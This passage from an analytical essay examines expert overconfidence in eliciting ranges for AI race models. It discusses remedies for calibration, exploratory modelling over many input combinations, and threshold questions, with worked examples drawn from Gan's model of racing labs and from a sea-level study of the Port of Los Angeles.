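AI panellists also give ranges that are too narrow. Lorenz and Fritz found that their panels' ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80% of cases, and they warn readers not to treat the ranges as calibrated confidence intervals.

### Modellers narrow ranges too

Even if experts give wide ranges, the modeller may test only part of them. In an appendix, Gan repeats the analysis of three racing labs for full-speed takeoffs of 9 to 36 months and describes 36 months as a slow case. The same appendix cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's own model, with medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years, all longer than 36 months.

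All of those forecasts give more than a 10% chance that takeoff will last longer than the longest case Gan tested. The forecast with a 9-month median also gives a 50% chance that takeoff will be shorter than the shortest case, which leaves less than a 40% chance that it will last between 9 and 36 months.

Gan varies the length of the takeoff from 9 to 36 months to check how much the results depend on that one input, and does not present these limits as a 90% range. Within them, the results mostly hold. If a head start keeps its baseline effect on the prize, the chance of catastrophe from racing is 77% with a 9-month takeoff and 66% with a 36-month one. The test shows only that the length of the takeoff hardly matters up to three years, but a reader could easily conclude that the same is true of longer takeoffs.

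The tests also hold fixed other inputs that an expert might expect to change. For every length of takeoff, Gan adjusts the model so that full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Someone who expects a 15-year takeoff might think labs would have time to learn from smaller accidents, and so put the risk much lower. The modeller would have to test a long takeoff and a low risk together to represent that view.

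### Why a race is worse than a volcano

Scientists who give ranges for volcanic activity can look at earlier eruptions. But nobody has seen two powers compete to build AI more capable than people, so no seed question can test whether an expert understands such a contest. Colson and Cooke cite Granger Morgan's warning that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. Enmity and risk tolerance depend entirely on behaviour, and the length of a lead depends partly on it.

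In the persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. The most accurate quarter were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. A modeller therefore can't use short-term scores to choose between the optimists and the pessimists, although some long-term estimates may still be better than others.

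Experts on a panel share sources and so tend to be wrong together. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) recorded where each true value fell within each expert's distribution across 40 panels, and found an average correlation of 0.39 between experts. On panels that were accurate as a whole, the experts who agreed most with their colleagues about which values their ranges would contain tended to be more accurate, but on inaccurate panels they tended to be less accurate. A race modeller can't know in advance whether a panel is accurate, so agreement among its experts is not a reliable sign that their ranges are right.

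A range also depends on the assumptions of the model used to calculate it. *Divergence vs. Decision P-values* (2023) makes this point about statistical intervals, which may be narrow only because the background assumptions are wrong. It recommends calling them "compatibility intervals", because they show which values fit the assumed model.

Converting risk tolerance to enmity has the same weakness. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that a developer's tolerance in the two-option example is between 18% and 22%. The two-option formula then gives an enmity of 0.57 to 0.71, while the rule from Abraham and colleagues gives 0.65 to 0.85. Most of the second range is outside the first. More careful questioning would not have revealed the difference, because nobody asked the expert to choose a formula.

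### Remedies and what they achieve

McKenzie and colleagues describe attempts to reduce overconfidence in ranges as "only modestly successful". The easiest is to change the order of the questions. In IDEA, experts give both limits before their best guess and state their confidence last, so they don't have to work out what a "90% range" should look like. Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tried this in 2010 with epidemiologists, public health specialists and ecologists. After conversion to 80% ranges, the experts' ranges contained the true value 68% of the time, which is much better than usual but still short of 80%.

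The conversion can undo some of the benefit. Suppose an expert states 80% confidence in a range that should get only 50%. Stretching the range in proportion to reach 90% makes it only one eighth wider, which would raise its real coverage to about 55% if the expert's errors follow a normal distribution. It would still enter the model as a 90% range.

Another easy remedy is to ask experts why the truth might lie outside their range. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1980 that people's confidence became more realistic when they wrote down reasons against the answer they had chosen, while reasons in favour did not help. Their questions had two possible answers, so the finding may not carry over fully to ranges. For an AI race, the organiser might say, "It is 2030, and the lead turned out to be three times your upper limit. What happened?" If the expert immediately describes a ban on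 chip sales that worked, the organiser can then ask how likely such a ban is. This addresses the habit of thinking about only one future, but it can't reveal possibilities that nobody in the room can imagine.

If there are past data on a quantity, the organisers can also show experts how much it has varied. The American lead over China ranged from 4 to 14 months between 2023 and 2025 on Epoch AI's index. An expert who gives 6 to 9 months for 2028 should be able to explain why they expect the lead to vary less than it has in the past. In the persuasion tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend.

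Modellers can also widen the ranges themselves, using the experts' past errors. If an expert's 90% ranges have held the truth only half the time, and the errors are roughly normal, the ranges need to be about 2.4 times as wide. The calculation below stretches a lead of 4 to 12 months on a logarithmic scale, so that the lower limit stays above zero:

| Past coverage of 90% ranges | Multiplier | Widened range for the lead |
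|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 2.4 to 20 months |
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.8 to 26 months |
| 30% | 4.3 | 0.7 to 72 months |

Assuming a normal distribution is generous to the experts. Cooke finds that experts' percentage errors are very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous errors occur often enough that the average never stabilizes. With a Cauchy distribution, which is extremely fat-tailed, the multiplier at 50% coverage would be 6.3 instead of 2.4.

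A modeller can adjust the ranges without choosing a distribution by using ten seed questions. For each one, the modeller divides the distance between the middle of the range and the truth by half the width of the range. A result above 1 means the truth fell outside the range. The modeller then multiplies the width of every new range by the largest of the ten results. If a new question is of the same kind as the seeds, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its result will be the largest of the eleven, so coverage should be about 91%.

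An expert's errors on one kind of question may not show how much to widen their ranges for another. Errors about benchmark dates can justify widening the range for the length of a lead, but they are a weak guide to the expert's errors about Beijing's enmity. Experts who learn that the modeller will widen their ranges may also start giving narrower ones to compensate.

### Using several experts to widen a range

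An envelope of all the experts' ranges works well when they make different mistakes. If six experts' ranges each had an independent 50% chance of containing the true value, there would be a 98% chance that at least one range, and therefore the envelope, contained it. If all six experts relied on the same mistaken report and gave much the same range, the envelope's chance would still be about 50%. Cooke's correlation of 0.39 suggests that real panels fall between these cases.

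There is better evidence for mixing the experts' distributions with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues tested such mixtures on a fifth of each study's seed questions at a time. The average accuracy score across the 49 studies was 0.54, about what a perfectly calibrated source would get (0.5), even though most of the individual experts were badly calibrated. Each test used only a few questions, so it could have missed moderate overconfidence. Averaging the experts' limits instead can lose this advantage. Colson and Cooke report that ranges made this way failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

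But mixing requires a weight for every expert or theory, and under deep uncertainty nobody may be able to justify those weights. A modeller can then keep a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose one theory implies a 30% chance that a lead will outlast a one-year pause and another implies 70%. The modeller records both figures, because averaging them to 50% would give the theories equal weight without justification. An expert can also answer with an interval, such as "between 30% and 70%".

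Letting experts give a range for each probability records their doubt about the probabilities themselves, which a single distribution leaves out. It doesn't cover the possibility that the right theory is one nobody proposed, and it makes experts harder to score, since an answer of "between 0% and 100%" can never be wrong. Cooke and colleagues insist that analysts should represent uncertainty as subjective probability and not as imprecision. That is reasonable for a panel with good seed questions but less convincing for enmity, where an expert may make up an exact probability just to fill in the form.

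### Can a range be too wide?

One objection to widening the ranges is that it defeats the purpose of asking experts. If enmity is measured on the usual scale from 0 to 1, a range of 0 to 1 is certain to contain the true value but gives no information about it. Colson and Cooke make the same criticism of a range of 0.03 to 0.90 for a proportion, compared with one of 0.05 to 0.10. If both come from statistically accurate experts, the narrower range is more useful.

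The objection is right about ranges that are wider than the expert's real uncertainty. A scoring rule can discourage ranges that are too wide as well as ranges that are too narrow. For a 90% range, one standard rule adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the truth falls outside it, and a lower score is better. Suppose one expert gives 5 to 9 months for a lead and another gives 2 to 20. If the lead turns out to be 7 months, they score 4 and 18. If it turns out to be 14 months, they score 104 and 18. Experts do best on average by giving their honest 5th and 95th percentiles. However, the rule needs a true value to score against, so it can be used for leads but not for the chance of a disaster that has yet to happen.

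Overconfidence isn't inevitable, either. In one study, professional auditors gave 98% ranges for account balances, and 93% of the true values fell inside. The researchers had trained them in detail and let them revise their answers, which may explain the result better than their auditing experience does. In 26 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best expert on the panel passed the accuracy test. The best of ten people will often pass partly through luck, but luck doesn't explain all the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of its shuffled versions in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if experts differed only by chance.

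*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (2008) reviews research finding that people in well-calibrated professions get regular, detailed feedback on how often they are wrong, as expert bridge players do after every hand. Experience without that feedback is not enough to make experts well calibrated, and experts who are wrong often blame something other than their own judgment.

Experts get much more feedback on some inputs to AI race models than on others. Someone who forecasts how long Chinese developers will take to match each new American model can check each forecast within a year, and could become well calibrated after a few dozen attempts. An expert who estimates how much safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe may go a whole career without learning whether any of their ranges were right.

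## What can a race model conclude from wide ranges?

When modellers widen experts' ranges to allow for overconfidence, a range will often contain a value at which the model's conclusion changes, such as the enmity of about 0.45 in the two-option example. The modellers then need to know which combinations of inputs lead to which result.

### Running the model many times

Exploratory modelling means running a model over many combinations of inputs to find the ones that change its conclusion. It is the basis of robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND for problems of deep uncertainty. Traditional planners write two or three scenarios, while users of this method simulate a large number of possible futures (Mogensen and Thorstad, *Tough enough?*, 2022).

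Suppose a panel gives ranges of 0.3 to 0.7 for enmity, 0.6 to 0.8 for the chance of winning by cutting corners, and 10% to 20% for the risk of disaster from doing so. Careful work still gives a 0.5 chance of winning and a 5% risk. Taking the lowest, middle and highest value of each range gives 27 combinations. The developer cuts corners in 15 of them and works carefully in 12. This table gives the lowest of the three chances of winning at which it cuts corners:

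| Enmity | 10% risk | 15% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Never | Never |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The developer cuts corners in 11 of the 12 runs that combine an enmity of at least 0.5 with a chance of winning of at least 0.7. It cuts corners in only four other runs, all at the lowest risk. The modeller should report this pattern. Using only the middle value of each range would show the developer cutting corners (by 0.72 to 0.71) and leave out the 12 runs in which it doesn't.

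*Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* (Sriver, Lempert and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to the Port of Los Angeles. The port could protect a container terminal against extreme floods during its next upgrade, for an extra 1% of the upgrade's cost. The team ran a cost-benefit model 500 times, varying five poorly known inputs, and protection paid for itself in 173 runs.

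A search algorithm then found three conditions that described most of those runs: the sea soon starts to rise much faster, short-term swings in sea level grow, and the terminal stays in use for more than 50 years. Protection paid off in 109 of the 113 runs that met all three conditions. The conditions miss another 64 runs in which protection paid off, but they are simple enough for a port manager to use.

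### Which conclusions survive

Gan's sensitivity tests show how one conclusion can hold across a wide range while another does not. In the runs below, Gan varies the prize share and keeps κ, the sensitivity of the prize to a head start, at 0.075:

| Prize share | Computing power racing labs spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe: racing | Common rule | Common rule with at most 12 months' delay |
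|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% | 6% | 47% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 6% | 47% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% | 6% | 47% |

The prize share makes no difference under a common rule, because the labs all finish together and speed doesn't help any of them win. Gan gives the last column only for the 50% case, but the same reasoning applies to the other cases. Racing is more dangerous than the unrestricted common rule in every row, though the gap varies from 43 to 76 percentage points.

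Racing also remains more dangerous when Gan changes other inputs. With full-speed takeoffs of 9 to 36 months and κ unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is 66% to 79% for racing and 4% to 10% under a common rule. With safety yields from 0.75 to 2 times the baseline, the chance is 44% to 89% for racing and 3% to 7% under a common rule.

These runs are weaker evidence for a common rule than they seem. Gan proves that racing labs go faster than the rule would allow whenever the benefit of an extra month's delay grows with the labs' research share, so changing the other inputs mostly repeats what this assumption implies. If safety research achieved nothing, a delay would only expose people to dangerous models for longer, and neither racing labs nor a common rule would slow development. The runs also leave out foreign rivals, which could overtake labs following a common rule.

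The explanation for why labs race is less stable. Two forces, competition for the prize and each lab's disregard for the danger that its speed creates for the others, make racing labs go faster than the common rule. Gan removes these forces one at a time:

| | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75% | 25% |
| No competition for the prize | 12% | About 10% |
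| Each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 33% | About 8% |
| Common rule | 6% | 4% |

The two approximate figures follow from percentages that Gan reports. At a full-speed risk of 75%, removing competition closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan removes it first, but only 39% if Gan removes it second, for an average of 65%. At a full-speed risk of 25%, the average falls to 44%, so competition is no longer the main cause. A government that could use only one remedy would do better to weaken competition if the risk is 75%, and to make labs bear the full danger, perhaps through liability law, if it is 25%.

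No value of κ supports a 50% research share if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, if the risk at full speed is under about 11.8%, if the risk after a 12-month pause is over about 49%, or if more than about 79% of the danger comes from having models in use rather than from training stronger ones.

Discarding these cases would bias the results, because labs may race even harder in them. With κ unchanged and a takeoff of 9 or 12 months, the labs in Gan's model spend 95% of their computing power on capability research, the most the model allows. If the full-speed risk is below the 11.8% limit, impatience and indifference to others' losses are enough to push that share past 50%, even without a prize for speed. An expert who put the risk as low as the 5 to 10% medians from general surveys of AI researchers would therefore need a different assumption about how hard labs race.

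Gan mostly changes one input at a time. *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) criticises this kind of test because it misses effects that compound when several inputs change together. For example, a small prize and a low full-speed risk together could shrink the gap between racing and a common rule more than either would alone. A full exploratory analysis would include such combinations.

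### One distribution or many runs?

The usual alternative is to put a single joint probability distribution on all the inputs and calculate an expected result. Mogensen and Thorstad cite the philosopher John Broome, who recommends this for climate policy even though the evidence does not determine the probabilities. He advises making the best estimate one can and choosing the policy with the highest expected value.

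This approach ranks the options and uses what experts know about which combinations of input values are likely, whereas an exploratory analysis can treat far-fetched and plausible combinations alike. If an exploratory analysis shows a minister that a policy fails under three conditions, the minister still has to judge how likely those conditions are.

Supporters of robust decision making reply that the best policy under one's best guess could be disastrous under other probabilities that fit the evidence equally well. Sriver and colleagues add that a single distribution treats well-measured quantities and barely understood ones alike, which can make the result look more certain than it is. Lempert (2025) also argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that advice based on predictions can undermine trust. Someone who rejects an estimate of a 75% risk of catastrophe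 may dismiss any conclusion that depends on it, but could still accept a statement of what would follow if the risk were that high.

Mogensen and Thorstad raise a difficult objection to the exploratory approach. Analysts who prefer the policy that does well in the most futures may be implicitly treating every future as equally likely. For example, adding an enmity of 0.1 to the grid of 27 runs creates nine more runs, and the developer works carefully in all nine. The share of runs in which it cuts corners drops from 56% to 42%, without any new evidence about the developer.

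Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that analysts who count probability distributions instead of futures could reply that, if no single distribution is correct, the count need not be a probability. They find the objection harder to escape when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen. A modeller can avoid most of the problem by never reporting a share of runs as a probability. The pattern in the 27 runs does not depend on the count. After the nine additions, the developer still cuts corners in 11 of the 12 runs with high enmity and a high chance of winning.

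Analysts can also leave probabilities until the end, as Sriver and colleagues did. They calculated that protecting the terminal would be worthwhile if the three conditions had at least a 7% chance of occurring together. The threshold is low because protection was cheap and saved up to 20 times its cost in a few runs. Under two sets of sea-level projections, the first condition had a 14% to 16% chance. If the other two were equally likely and all three were independent, each of the other two would need a probability of about two thirds to reach 7%.

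That seemed too high, since the port's past terminals had not lasted 50 years and the required growth in sea-level swings was at the upper end of the evidence. The team concluded that the port could reasonably decline to protect this terminal. A conventional analysis with one joint distribution gave the same advice, so the case doesn't show that robust decision making leads to better choices. But the port did learn from the robust analysis which beliefs would have to change to justify the investment.

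### Asking only about the threshold

Once a modeller knows the input value at which the conclusion changes, experts may not need to give a full range. For the two-option example, the organisers can ask about a single gamble: "How likely is it that this developer would prefer a 55% chance of its own safe victory, with disaster otherwise, to a rival's certain safe victory?"

Experts answer this question with one number, while IDEA requires four. The question also avoids some unnecessary disagreements. For example, enmity ranges of 0.5 to 0.7 and 0.8 to 1 don't overlap, but the experts who give them both think the developer will cut corners.

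A threshold can also be a probability. Suppose a government is considering a common rule that delays AI by at most 12 months, and regards the trouble of enforcing it as equivalent to 10 percentage points of catastrophe risk. In Gan's model, the rule lowers the risk by 28 points if the prize share is 50%, but by only 2 points if it is 25%, because the labs would already take about 29 months instead of 18. If these are the only two possibilities and q is the chance of the larger prize, the rule is worthwhile when

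28q + 2(1 − q) ≥ 10,

which means that q must be at least 31%. Experts who put q at 50% and 80% can give the government the same advice.

Threshold questions work less well when several inputs move the threshold. Within the ranges used for the 27 runs, the enmity threshold varies from 0.17 (a 0.8 chance of winning and a 10% risk) to 0.97 (a 0.6 chance and a 20% risk). An expert could be certain that enmity is above 0.45 and still not know what the developer will do. The organisers can specify the other inputs in the question, but using three values for each of two inputs would require nine questions, which would take up most of the time the panel had saved.

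Sriver and colleagues had a similar problem, because the later the acceleration in sea-level rise starts, the faster the sea must rise to justify protection. They expressed the threshold as a line instead of a single value. It is about 14 mm of extra rise a year if the acceleration starts in 2010, and 26 mm if it starts in 2050. A race modeller could similarly plot how the enmity threshold rises with the risk of disaster, then ask which side of the line a developer is on.

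Experts may also adjust their answers to support the policy they prefer. If they know that an enmity above 0.45 will lead to a recommendation for strict regulation, a supporter of regulation has a reason to raise an estimate from 0.44 to 0.46, and an opponent has a reason to do the reverse. That change would hardly affect a range, but it would reverse the answer to a threshold question. The reversal could matter a great deal to other people, because a developer with an enmity near 0.45 is almost indifferent between its two options, while everyone else faces a 15% risk of disaster under one and 5% under the other.

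The organisers can make this harder by asking about several gambles in random order and withholding the threshold until the panel has answered. Withholding it conflicts with the spirit of robust decision making, in which analysts and decision-makers examine together how assumptions affect a choice. One solution is to show the thresholds to officials but not to the experts who estimate the inputs.

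### Deciding what to ask next

The panel should spend more time on an input if narrowing its range could change the decision. At the port, the yearly chance of flooding that managers would tolerate was uncertain, anywhere from 5% to 50%, but it made little difference to whether protection was worth its cost. Asking experts to narrow that range would have wasted effort.

The 27 runs allow a rough comparison of the inputs. Someone who always guessed that the developer cuts corners would be right in 15 runs. Someone who knew only the risk of disaster, and guessed the more common choice at each level, would be right in 19, compared with 20 for someone who knew only enmity or only the chance of winning. These scores depend on the grid, so small differences between them mean little. The modeller should probably start with the chance of winning, because it depends partly on how long leads last,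 and experts can check their forecasts of leads against events.

The best input to study depends on the decision. In Gan's model, a better estimate of the safety yield probably wouldn't change whether racing or an unrestricted common rule ranks higher, unless the yield might be close to zero. To choose between weakening competition and making labs bear the danger, the government needs a better estimate of the full-speed risk. For the 12-month rule, the prize share matters only at some costs of enforcement. If the government put that cost at 40 points, the rule would not be worthwhile in any row of the table, so the government would have no reason to pay for a better estimate of the prize share.

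The width of a range is a poor guide to whether it needs more work. In one of Gan's other runs, which corresponds to a prize share of about 41%, the chance of catastrophe is 66% when labs race, 19 points more than under the 12-month rule. If the burden of enforcing the rule is judged as bad as a 10-point increase in that chance, a prize share range of 45% to 80% would therefore justify the rule, while the much narrower range of 20% to 40% would not settle whether to adopt it.

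Sometimes no panel can narrow the range that matters. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) advises decision-makers to manage uncertainty through their choice of action instead of relying on science to remove it. One way is to look for an option with small regret, meaning that in every future its result is close to that of the best option for that future. If enforcement subtracts 10 points, adopting the 12-month rule has a regret of 8 points when the prize share is 25%, and not adopting it has a regret of 24 points when the share is 75%. The rule is the safer choice by this test, though a government that was nearly certain the share was 25% could reasonably reject it.

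A government can also plan to change course. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) recommends measures that are useful in many futures or give cheap protection against the worst ones, and a review when events reach agreed signposts. One trigger that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes is AI automating more than half of AI research.

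For the 12-month rule, a better signpost would be the share of computing power that labs spend on capability research. With the other inputs at baseline, a share near 8% would suggest that the rule would achieve little, and one near 50% that it would lower the risk substantially. Auditors could measure this share directly, so the government would not have to rely on experts' estimates of the prize. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to independent audits of their safety controls. However, as Gan notes, the accord is voluntary, sets no limit on speed and does not require the companies to publish the results.
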